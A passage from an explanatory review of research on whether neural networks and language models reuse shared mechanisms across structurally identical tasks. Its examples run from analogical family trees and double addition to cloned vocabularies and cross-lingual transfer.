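| 100 relation labels instead of 10,000 | Doesn't appear |
| 1,000 relation labels | Can appear and later fade |
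| 90 per cent of analogical facts held out | Doesn't appear |
| Many atomic facts removed | Doesn't appear |
| Some copied labels replaced at random | Gets worse as more are replaced |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 instead of none | Appears sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | Doesn't appear |
| Embeddings of 64 numbers instead of 128 | Almost never appears |
| Embeddings of 512 numbers | Harder to learn than with 128 or 256 |

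Weight decay shrinks all the weights at each training step, which discourages solutions that need large ones. Hinton used a mild form of it. Minegishi and colleagues' network could still compose two relations at the strongest setting, and it could also do so when many atomic facts were removed. Composition improved steadily with model size, while analogy was best at intermediate widths. Deeper networks also did badly on analogy until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate. The problem with depth therefore came partly from the training settings, and the problem with width may too.

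In a four-layer network trained on the default settings, however, the embeddings for the two groups didn't line up, even though the groups had the same structure as before. Isomorphic training data makes a shared solution possible, but a network can also fit the data without one.

### Why similar entities move together

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how training leads a network to represent different entities similarly. In its example, the network is trained on three facts: a pika has feathers, a finch has feathers, and a pika is a bird. Real pikas are mammals, but this makes no difference to the network. The test is whether the network concludes that a finch is a bird.

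Xu and colleagues proved that training a simplified transformer on all three kinds of facts together leads to this conclusion. The model must output "feathers" for both the pika and the finch, so training makes their internal vectors point in almost the same direction. A connection from the pika's vector to "bird" then works for the finch too. The proof requires the facts about shared properties to appear more often than the others, but equal numbers were enough in experiments.

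The order of training also matters. A network that first learns that the pika and the finch have feathers, and then that the pika is a bird, infers that the finch is a bird too. If it first learns that the finch has feathers and the pika is a bird, and then that the pika has feathers, it can fit all three facts and still fail to make that inference. In the simplified network, the later phase trains the layer that takes the animals' vectors as input but doesn't change the vectors, so any that are far apart by then stay far apart. Experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

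Hinton's families are a harder case because counterparts never share an answer. For example, Christopher's wife is Penelope and Roberto's is Maria. The two men are alike only in that their wives, children and grandchildren are also counterparts, so no pair can align through a shared property, as the pika and the finch do. The leak between alphabets in Lampinen and colleagues' letter task shows one way this kind of alignment could start.

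### The same relation symbols in both domains

Counterparts in these experiments do share relation symbols. Hinton used one set of twelve relation inputs for both families, and Minegishi and colleagues copied the labels from one group to the other. Part of the match was therefore already in the input.

In Minegishi and colleagues' default setting, this is a strong clue. Each group has 90 ordered pairs of entities, and there are 10,000 possible labels, so about 99 per cent of pairs have a label that no other pair in their group has. Such a label occurs in two atomic facts, one in each group, and the entities in one are the counterparts of those in the other. A network could match the groups by using which entities come before the same labels, with little need to compare the wider structure. With 100 labels, only about 43 per cent of pairs have a label that is unique within their group. An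 entity's full set of nine labels would still identify it, but the clue is less direct, which may partly explain why analogy fails there.

Shared labels aren't enough for a network to learn the analogy. When Minegishi and colleagues held out 90 per cent of the analogical facts, the network didn't learn it, even though the labels still matched perfectly. Their experiment with random replacements can't show how much the labels contribute, because each replacement both damages the structure and removes a shared symbol. A cleaner test would be to rename every relation consistently in one group, which would keep the structure but remove all the shared symbols.

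Lampinen and colleagues did this with Hinton's families. They gave each family its own relation inputs, as if one used "uncle" and the other "zio", and trained 100 networks with a single hidden layer of 12 units. They broke each network's input weights down into 12 patterns and tested whether each pattern treated counterparts more alike than chance would predict. Every network had at least one such pattern, and the median was four. By chance, about 54 per cent of the networks would have had none.

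Removing the shared relation words also made a second matching possible. If we flip the Italian tree from left to right and swap the sexes, Christopher corresponds to Francesca, "father" corresponds to "mother", and every fact still has a counterpart. Hinton's shared relation words rule this out, because "father" can only match "father". Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned parts of both matchings. The shared words in Hinton's experiment therefore helped determine which matching the network learned, but a network can find shared structure without them. It is less clear whether it can then use facts about one family to answer withheld questions about the other, because Lampinen and colleagues compared the weights and reported no test on withheld facts.

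## Small networks given the same operation more than once

Adding two pairs of numbers is about the simplest case of isomorphic tasks, because even the operation and the range of numbers are the same. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do this and found that they largely learned addition separately for each pair.

### Finding the weights a task needs

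Csordás and colleagues compared the weights used to compute each sum rather than the neurons. Two tasks can use the same neuron but with different weights, in which case they share little of the computation.

They first trained a network on the whole task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a set of on-off switches with one for each weight, on only one of the sums. A switch that is off sets its weight to zero. Each switch has an adjustable number lᵢ, which fixes the probability that it is on:

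P(weight i stays) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Every switch starts with a 90 per cent chance of being on. Training the mask reduces errors on the chosen sum, while a penalty on the total of the lᵢ pushes every switch towards off. A weight therefore tends to stay only if it is needed for the sum. The switches can't rescale a weight, because rescaling might let the mask build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

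If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the sum doesn't need, and two tasks seem to share more than they do. If it is too strong, the mask drops weights that the sum needs. Csordás and colleagues raised the penalty until a mask for the whole task began to lose accuracy, then lowered it slightly.

### Adding twice

The network received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d modulo 100 (the last two digits of each sum). Each number had its own input units and each sum its own output units. A feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, received one pair at a time because it couldn't use the same weights for two sums at once. Csordás and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that use the same weights at each time step and carry their internal state forward.

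The masks for the two sums had few weights in common. Csordás and colleagues then removed all the weights in the mask for a + b and tested what was left:

| Network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs shown together | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair after the other | 4% | 96% |

Before the removal, the networks got both sums right almost every time, whereas guessing would score 1 per cent. Removing the weights for c + d instead gave a similar result, with c + d failing and a + b surviving. The survival of c + d in the first test suggests that the networks used separate adders, since removing a single shared adder would have broken c + d too. The failure of a + b is little evidence of this, because the removal also took its input and output weights.

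To check that masks can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other. This removed any difference between the pairs in the hidden layers, and the two masks then shared almost all their hidden weights. The network could therefore have used one adder for both sums, but training hadn't led it to encode the two pairs alike.

The separation looked less clear in another test. When Csordás and colleagues kept all the input and output weights and removed only the hidden weights for one sum, the network was still about 90 per cent accurate on both sums. The hidden layers must contain spare ways to add, so a mask finds one sufficient set of weights, but there may be others. In the feedforward network, c + d also relied partly on spare weights, since its accuracy was only 62 per cent when the input and output layers kept just the weights that the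 whole task needed. Both LSTMs stayed above 90 per cent in the same test.

The networks also reused few weights when they learned tasks one after another. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled, using a different scramble for each of 11 tasks. The network could have undone each new scramble by changing only its first layer, but less than 20 per cent of a new task's weights came from earlier tasks until free weights ran short. It reused far more when the mask that selected each task's weights started with a strong bias towards old ones.

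### Adding and multiplying through the same units

In a companion experiment, a network either added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs specified which to perform. The masks overlapped most in the first and last layers. Removing the weights for addition from the feedforward network cut accuracy on multiplication to 69 per cent, and removing those for multiplication cut accuracy on addition to 20 per cent. In the LSTM, removing either set cut accuracy on both operations to 6 per cent or less. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains why removing its weights did so much damage.

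Two different operations therefore depended on each other more than two copies of the same operation did. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that routing is the obstacle. To use one adder twice, a network has to bring it both pairs of numbers in the same encoding and send the results to different places. But the weights that carry the numbers also transform them, and nothing in the training favors a common encoding for the two routes.

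The two experiments differ in both the operation and the connections, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. Two different operations with separate inputs and outputs would make a useful control. The copied weights are better evidence for the routing explanation, because the operation stayed the same and only the connections changed. But separate connections don't always prevent sharing. Lampinen and colleagues gave each of Hinton's families its own inputs and outputs, and every network still treated some counterparts alike. Their networks had only 12 hidden units, while Csordás and colleagues' main feedforward network for double addition had 2,000 in each hidden layer. Csordás and colleagues report that networks too small for their task tend to share more.

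### Fifteen tasks in one recurrent network

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found much more reuse in recurrent networks trained on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to people and animals. In MemoryPro, the network receives a cue indicating a direction, has to remember the direction after the cue disappears, and then responds in that direction. MemoryAnti is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. All the tasks use the same stimulus and output units, and an extra "rule" input indicates which task to perform.

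A network's state is the activity of all its units at one moment, which we can picture as a point. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change while the inputs stay constant. Nearby states can move toward it or away from it. A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation. For example, a ring attractor is a ring of fixed points that draws the state onto it but doesn't move it along the ring, so the state's position can store a direction after the cue has gone.

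To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task to the other in steps of 0.05:

input = (1 − α) × rule for task A + α × rule for task B

They located the fixed points at each value of α from 0 to 1. If the relevant points moved smoothly as α changed and kept their stability, they counted the motif as shared. In a network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring persisted at every value of α. When the cue appeared, the network's state moved to different places in the two tasks, but in both tasks the network then used the ring to store the direction of the response.

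In networks trained on all 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring. Two tasks that required sorting directions into categories shared fixed points that stored the category. However, DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, shared no detectable motif with ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction. Driscoll and colleagues couldn't rule out a shared motif for this pair, because a different path between the two rules might have given a smooth change. They also found shared motifs in networks nearly ten times larger and without noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the reuse.

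Lesions gave more direct evidence. Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by the parts of tasks in which their activity varied most with the stimulus, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing one group impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, the network still processed the cue almost normally, but the ring no longer rotated into alignment with the output, so the response didn't properly reflect the stored direction. Silencing another group impaired performance on tasks that required a response in the direction opposite the stimulus, but hardly affected those that required a response in the same direction.

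Shared motifs also predicted how quickly networks learned a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, then taught them MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from its new rule input. Networks trained on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together supply the reversal and the memory, learned it about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, neither of which involves a reversal, learned it much more slowly and less consistently.

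### Whether common inputs and outputs explain the difference

Driscoll and colleagues' tasks share their output units and most of their inputs, so the reuse fits Csordás and colleagues' explanation. But DelayAnti and ReactPro also share those units, and they apparently don't share a motif. Shared connections may make reuse easier, but reuse also seems to depend on what the tasks require.

Two of the tasks, IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2, receive the direction through different stimulus units, but the network still stores it on the same ring, so the inputs don't have to be entirely the same. The two tasks have the same outputs, though, so this doesn't show what would happen if inputs and outputs were both separate, as in double addition. Recurrence alone can't explain the sharing either, since Csordás and colleagues' LSTMs were recurrent and used separate mechanisms for the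 two sums. A direct test would be to give MemoryPro and MemoryAnti their own input and output units and look for a common ring.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the two groups measured. Csordás and colleagues compared weights, while Driscoll and colleagues mostly compared activity, which can look the same even when the connections differ. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two tiny recurrent networks that trace exactly the same path and have the same local stability. Only one has a connection from y to x, so nudging y affects x only in that network. The paper then examines such nudges in a 256-unit network trained on the same 15 tasks. Memory tasks had pathways that lasted through the delay, while tasks with immediate responses had more local effects. Such tests could show whether tasks with a common ring also use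 the same connections.

### Fractured entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposed that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if a network handles one idea, such as how to add, with several disconnected pieces. It is entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another.

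Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel shows what that unit does. They took a skull-drawing network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed from. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but new random starting weights, to draw the same skull.

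The skull is nearly symmetric, so colouring its left and right halves are tasks with nearly the same structure. In the Picbreeder network, symmetric patterns appeared in early layers and later layers built on them. In the trained network, the two sides didn't look symmetric until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

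Both halves of the skull use the same input and output units, so sharing units wasn't enough for reuse here. The trained network would also have had to learn to treat positions left and right of the centre alike, which is a separate routing problem.

Kumar and colleagues studied three pictures and judged the patterns mostly by eye, which is limited evidence for a claim about neural networks in general. They didn't ablate the weights for one half of the skull to see whether the other half stayed intact. The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its pictures came from networks that already had an orderly way to draw them. The skull's ancestors, for example, were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper and acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified method.

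They also give examples from language models. GPT-3 correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets such questions right. Neither result shows how the models add. A model can use one procedure throughout and still fail on some material because the procedure is harder to carry out there, as with the versions of the Tower of Hanoi. It can also use several procedures and answer everything correctly.

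Two follow-ups suggest that the outcome depends on the details of training. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a Picbreeder network's sparse wiring but retrained the remaining weights from random values. Some symmetric patterns returned, though the result never matched the original. Removing neurons that nearly duplicated others also helped, but the benefit peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Do and colleagues scored networks by the fraction of weights they could change slightly before another AI model stopped recognising the pictured object, which measures robustness to damage rather than reuse.

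Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, found the same contrast with a Picbreeder butterfly. They then added a second network that tried to compress the first network's activity and reconstruct it:

total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets how much weight the reconstruction gets. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this pushed the first network towards them, and its hidden units matched the butterfly's structure more closely. The same method sped up grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can solve new ones. On division modulo 97, a transformer needed about one-twelfth as many steps to solve new problems as it did with weight decay alone. Conventional training can therefore reach more orderly solutions when the training objective rewards them, but faster grokking doesn't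 show that a network uses one mechanism for several tasks.

### Separate directions in the same weights

Whether a network reuses a mechanism can also depend on the level at which we look. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers to compute x + y, x × y and x² + y², all modulo 97. The three tasks shared inputs and layers, but each had its own output weights. For each task, Xu found the directions in which changing the network's activity most affected its errors on that task. These directions define the task's subspace, a small part of the space of possible activity.

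The tasks' subspaces overlapped by 0.06 to 0.12 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. If each contained ten directions, random subspaces would overlap by about 10/128, or 0.08, in the smaller models and 0.04 in the largest, so the measured overlap was close to chance. Removing ten directions for addition cut addition accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than one point. Every major weight matrix still contributed to all three tasks, so a count of shared matrices would suggest complete reuse even though the subspaces suggest almost none.

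Multiplication modulo 97 can be turned into addition. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 25 is 5², 28 is 5³, and their product modulo 97 is 21, which is 5⁵. A network could therefore multiply by converting numbers to exponents and adding them, although it would have to add modulo 96 instead of 97. The separate subspaces don't suggest that Xu's networks reused addition in this way, but Xu didn't test for it.

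Language models also seem to handle related operations largely separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the 100 neurons most important for addition in each layer with the 100 most important for subtraction, and found average overlaps of 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the digit's position. That is low, but two random sets of 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000 would share only about one.

Reuse may be easier when a network can bring different inputs to the same place before computing with them. Csordás and colleagues suggested that attention might help if the operations had the same inputs and outputs. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer that seems to work this way. It adds numbers that appear either directly or as the values of variables. Attention in the second layer fetches the values, and the MLP block in that layer is critical to computing the sum. When a problem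 with variables and a problem with plain numbers had the same underlying sum, the network's internal activity was very similar for both. It was less similar when the sums differed.

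## One language written in two vocabularies

The networks in the double-addition experiment largely learned addition twice, and a language model might similarly learn a whole language twice. Researchers test this with cloned languages. They number the tokens of an ordinary vocabulary from 0 to V − 1, then copy each token by adding V to its number. If V is 16,000 and "the" is token 12, its copy is token 16,012. Each training text uses only the original tokens or only the copies.

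Cloned languages have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies, so they are isomorphic by construction. But they have no tokens in common, and the embeddings of "the" and its copy normally start as unrelated random vectors. The model can learn that the two match only from how each is used in its own language.

### Even and uneven splits

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small transformers on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, divided between two or more copies of English. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is like having to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also compared each model with models trained on a single copy:

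token efficiency = tokens a one-copy model needs for the same perplexity / tokens the model saw in that copy

A value above 1 means that text in the other copies helped, and a value below 1 means that it got in the way.

| Training text | Perplexity, main copy | Perplexity, other copies | Token efficiency, main copy | Token efficiency, other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, all the text | 21.9 | – | 1 | – |
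| One copy, half the text | 25.3 | – | 1 | – |
| One copy, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | – | 1 | – |
| Two copies, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Ten equal copies | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with half the text | 24.6 | 33.4 | 1.15 | 3.56 |

With an even split, the model trained on 600 million tokens of each copy but did worse than a model trained on 600 million tokens of one copy alone. With a 90/10 split, the rare copy had 120 million tokens, yet the model predicted it as well as a one-copy model would after about 250 million, and its performance on the common copy did not suffer.

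The uneven split also made the model treat the copies more alike internally. Schäfer and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

| What they compared | 50/50 | 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of matching tokens | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Activations in layer 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Activations in layer 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
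| Gradients | 0.07 | 0.53 |

(An appendix gives the 0.28 for a 95/5 split instead.) A gradient is the direction in which training on a particular text would change the weights. At a gradient similarity of 0.07, training on one copy does almost nothing for the other, while at 0.53 it often improves both. The activations are harder to interpret, because even unrelated texts can produce similar ones. The even-split model's 0.83 in layer 6 is no higher than the 0.84 that English and French reached in another model, so the rise between the two columns is better evidence than the values.

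### Why an uneven split might help

A model that sees mostly one copy soon has layers that process it well. It can then improve quickly on the rare copy by moving the rare tokens' embeddings towards their counterparts, so that the same layers can process them. With an even split, both copies develop at the same pace, so neither has better-trained layers for the other to use. Schäfer and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but two of their results fit it. In word2vec, a simpler model in which the copies share no weights, an uneven split didn't align the embeddings. Changing the split during training also lowered perplexity. When they trained on three times as much text, with a 90/10 split for the first half of training and 10/90 for the second, the two copies reached perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3. A constant 50/50 split gave 22.2 for both, although each copy had the same total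 amount of text.

Training had to mix the two copies somewhat throughout. When a model trained on only one copy and then only the other, its perplexity on the first copy rose above a billion.

Token efficiency was higher with ten equal copies than with two. Each of the ten had a tenth of the text, but the model's perplexity was about 36, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth alone. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a network without room for ten separate mechanisms has to share mechanisms between copies. When one copy had half the text, the model predicted the other nine better, even though each had about 67 million tokens instead of 120 million. The sharing was still far from complete, since a model that fully treated the copies as one language could have approached a perplexity of 21.9.

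### The cost of each extra copy

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, compared models with that ideal. They use "compartmentalization" for a model's failure to connect different presentations of the same content, so that it learns some or all of the content separately for each. They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion weights on 131 billion tokens, divided equally among up to eight copies of English. Their main measure was

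slowdown = training steps needed with several copies / training steps needed with one

for the same loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. With eight copies, a 42-million-weight model needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5. If it had shared nothing and had plenty of room, the slowdown would have been about 8, so it probably shared something.

Longer training didn't close the gap. After a million steps, a 15-million-weight model's loss was 0.154 higher with two copies than with one, and 0.310 higher with four, so its perplexity was about 17 and 36 per cent higher, respectively. In the largest model, two copies still raised the loss by about 0.15, and eight copies raised it by roughly 0.4.

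These models could have shared much more. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting embeddings, the model learned as fast as it would have with one copy, even though the embeddings were free to drift apart. They also trained a model on one copy, then duplicated its embeddings and output weights. After a brief rise in error, it handled up to eight copies as well as it had handled one. So a shared solution exists, but training from an ordinary random start doesn't find it. The same was true of the double-addition networks.

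Learning to translate between vocabularies wasn't enough to make the models share mechanisms across them. Howe and Wingate added training examples that gave the same text in two vocabularies, one after the other. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but for most numbers of vocabularies, their loss on ordinary text hardly improved. With eight vocabularies, the loss fell once translations made up enough of the training data. In the largest model, translations had to make up half the data for this to happen, and with only two vocabularies they made the loss worse. In a small model, strong weight decay lowered the threshold for sharing from eight vocabularies to six.

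The pattern was similar for a training penalty that pulls together a model's activations for the same text in different copies. The penalty removed about 84 per cent of the extra loss with six or eight copies, 26 per cent with four and none with two. But the result for two copies depended on the settings. When Howe and Wingate contrasted each text with many more texts, the extra loss fell from 0.154 to 0.088. Most of their experiments are single runs, so the exact thresholds may be unreliable.

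Separate vocabularies can also work better than a shared one. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate trained a small model on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as biographies and as questions with answers. With one vocabulary for both formats, the model completed 18.8 per cent of the facts in biographies. With a separate vocabulary for each, it completed 51.5 per cent. When trained on biographies alone, it completed 83.8 per cent. The two formats seem to have competed for the model's capacity, and separate vocabularies reduced the interference.

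### Facts that stay in one copy

Perplexity mixes together grammar, style and knowledge. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, isolated knowledge by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. They inserted each fact into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording, and later tested it with multiple-choice questions. For questions in language A, they fitted

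accuracy = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

cross-lingual equivalence = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 25 per cent means that reading a fact four times in B helps as much as reading it once in A.

The score for two equal copies of English was −2.6 per cent in a model with 360 million weights and −1.5 per cent in one with 7 billion. Noise can push the estimate slightly below zero, so both results amount to no transfer. Training on the same texts in both copies, apart from the invented facts, gave a score of −0.1 per cent.

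The smaller model had nevertheless arranged the two sets of embeddings in similar ways. Matching tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.012, but Gaber and colleagues raised it to 0.560 by applying a linear transformation to one set, even for tokens they hadn't used to find the transformation. The two sets were about as similar in structure as embeddings from separately trained models. The model had apparently learned the structure of English separately for each vocabulary.

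Gaber and colleagues then tried to connect the copies in the smaller model:

| Change | Cross-lingual equivalence |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| Keep 20% of each embedding identical to its counterpart's | 8.6% |
| Keep 50% identical | 82.7% |
| Keep 90% identical | 95.8% |
| Start with identical embeddings, then let them change | 78.6% |
| Share 0.5% of tokens, which make up 29% of running text | 43.1% |
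| Share 2% of tokens, which make up 50% of running text | 59.9% |
| Share 64% of tokens, which make up 96% of running text | 89.0% |
| Swap words between copies in 60% of documents | 71.8% |
| Use one set of tokens for both copies, but with different meanings | −2.6% |

A few shared tokens can therefore help a lot if they are common words with the same meaning in both copies. Identical starting embeddings helped less here than in Howe and Wingate's experiments, perhaps because recalling a rarely mentioned fact is a harder test than predicting ordinary text.

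English and Arabic were much harder to connect. They scored 0.9 per cent in the smaller model, and swapping words between them raised this only to 2.2 per cent. Gaber and colleagues raised the score to 12.6 per cent by replacing each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The same method raised English and Russian from 1.9 to 23.3 per cent. Shuffling the Arabic dictionary reduced the score to 3.0 per cent, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3 per cent, so the shared tokens had to share meanings too. Even with the correct dictionary, a fact read in one language helped far less in the other.

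The exact percentages depend on how they are calculated. A straight line fits the data imperfectly, because a model learns more from early exposures than from later ones. A curve fits better and mostly preserves the ranking, but it lowers the score for identical starting embeddings to 45.1 per cent. It also lowers the score for the Arabic dictionary to 0.49 per cent, compared with 0.15 per cent without the dictionary. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve can't cleanly separate the value of foreign exposures from its other parameters. Under either method, ordinary training shares almost nothing between clones, but the size of the dictionary's benefit is uncertain.

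Scale didn't help the clones, but it raised the figure for English and Arabic from 0.9 to 5.9 per cent without any dictionary. However, both 2026 studies of clones split the text evenly between the two vocabularies. Schäfer and colleagues found that an uneven split helped more with longer training and in their largest model, which had about 300 million weights. It is not yet known whether an uneven split would also help a model with 7 billion weights transfer facts between the vocabularies.

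### A grammatical rule with new words

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grammatical rule carries over to a new vocabulary. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is closer. A model trained only on sentences like "Dogs play the cello" could learn either that verbs agree with the subject or that they agree with the nearest noun.

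They trained small models on one language and then on English, from which they had removed the sentences that settle the question. Half of the models had seen such sentences in their first language. During the English stage, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer layers, so the model had to adapt mainly through its embeddings. They then measured how much the earlier evidence improved accuracy on English agreement, in percentage points:

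| First language | All natural overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

When the first language is also English and the two languages share no tokens, the second is a clone of the first. Almost all the benefit then disappears, and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The layers were frozen, so they still held whatever they had learned about agreement, but the new embeddings apparently didn't give access to it. Similarly, some of the students who had memorised the general's story didn't think of it when they faced the tumour problem.

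The effects are small. In the best case, with English as the first language and all tokens shared, accuracy rose from 56.0 to 61.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On a second test, made from naturally occurring sentences, only English as a first language gave a clear benefit. Ordinary training also updates the layers and the embeddings together, which might make transfer easier.

### Shared circuits in English and Chinese

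Studies of models trained on real languages have found much more sharing. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, short English and Chinese texts that stop just before a name. In one, Susan and Mary go to a bar and Susan hands a drink to someone, so the missing name is "Mary". The Chinese texts have nearly the same structure. The team measured how often each attention head made a large contribution, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an English past-tense task. Most of the important heads also had the same role in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one.

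Zhang and colleagues found similar circuits in two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese. Those models can't share components, so they learned much the same algorithm independently. Finding the same algorithm in two languages is therefore weak evidence that a model learned it in one and reused it in the other. The overlap in attention heads within BLOOM is better evidence of reuse, though it comes from one task and one pair of languages.

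When two languages differ in grammar, a model can use part of the same mechanism for both and add components for one of them. English marks the past tense on the verb, as in "walked", but Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, some heads helped copy the right verb in both languages, while the last few MLP blocks mattered mainly in English. Switching off those blocks reduced how often the model's top answer was the correct English verb from 58 to 18 per cent of prompts. In Chinese, the share stayed at about 25 per cent.

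Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for sharing across all the layers of a model. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was divided among five languages:

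H = −Σ p_l log p_l

where p_l is the share of its activity that occurs in language l. After they rescaled H to run from 0 to 1, a feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores about 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern appeared whether English made up 90 or 20 per cent of the training text, and also in a model trained without English. It didn't appear in four-layer models. Features that are active in several languages don't necessarily have the same function in each. Harrasse and colleagues did test the language-specific features near the output. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language much more likely.

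These results are consistent with the finding that facts stay in one language. A model can finish the sentence about Susan and Mary by copying a name from it, without recalling any stored fact. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, adding Arabic text improved a model's perplexity on English from 20.5 to 19.5, even though almost no facts carried over. A model that shares one mechanism between languages therefore may not share others, such as those for arithmetic or refusing harmful requests.

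### What real languages have that clones lack

Real languages often share names, numerals, punctuation and related words. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested how much this overlap matters by training models on English and one other language, with or without shared tokens. They then trained each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. Without shared tokens, accuracy fell from 75 to 43 per cent in Spanish and from 61 to 33 per cent in Arabic. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

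For Arabic, keeping only the half of the shared tokens with the most similar meanings preserved the full 61 per cent, while keeping only the other half gave 49 per cent. The tokens with similar meanings were less frequent, so their advantage didn't come from appearing more often. In Arabic and Chinese text, they were often English words in the middle of a sentence. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) likewise reports that transfer from English tends to be better for languages that share more vocabulary with it, such as Indonesian, than for those that share little, such as Hebrew.

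An uneven split doesn't seem to help real languages as it helps clones. With a 90/10 split of English and French, Schäfer and colleagues found that French gained a little at first, but the gain disappeared with longer training. Without shared tokens, the similarity between gradients was 0.05, compared with 0.04 for an even split. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* found that information about a text's language was more prominent in a model trained on an uneven mixture than in one trained on a balanced mixture. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained larger models, with 3 billion weights, and found that adding English while keeping the amount of other text fixed made almost no difference to the other languages. Those languages should have improved if a dominant language encouraged sharing as strongly as it does between clones.

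Real training text also includes documents in more than one language, such as translations and language lessons. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing these documents cut a standard translation score by 56 per cent. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by less than 10 per cent, and scores for understanding and reasoning barely changed. Some of the languages tested, including Spanish and French, share many tokens with English, and those shared tokens may have been enough to connect the languages without the mixed documents. Howe and Wingate's clones shared no tokens, and most of the models trained on them learned to translate between the clones but shared little else across them.

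## Two word-selection tasks in GPT-2

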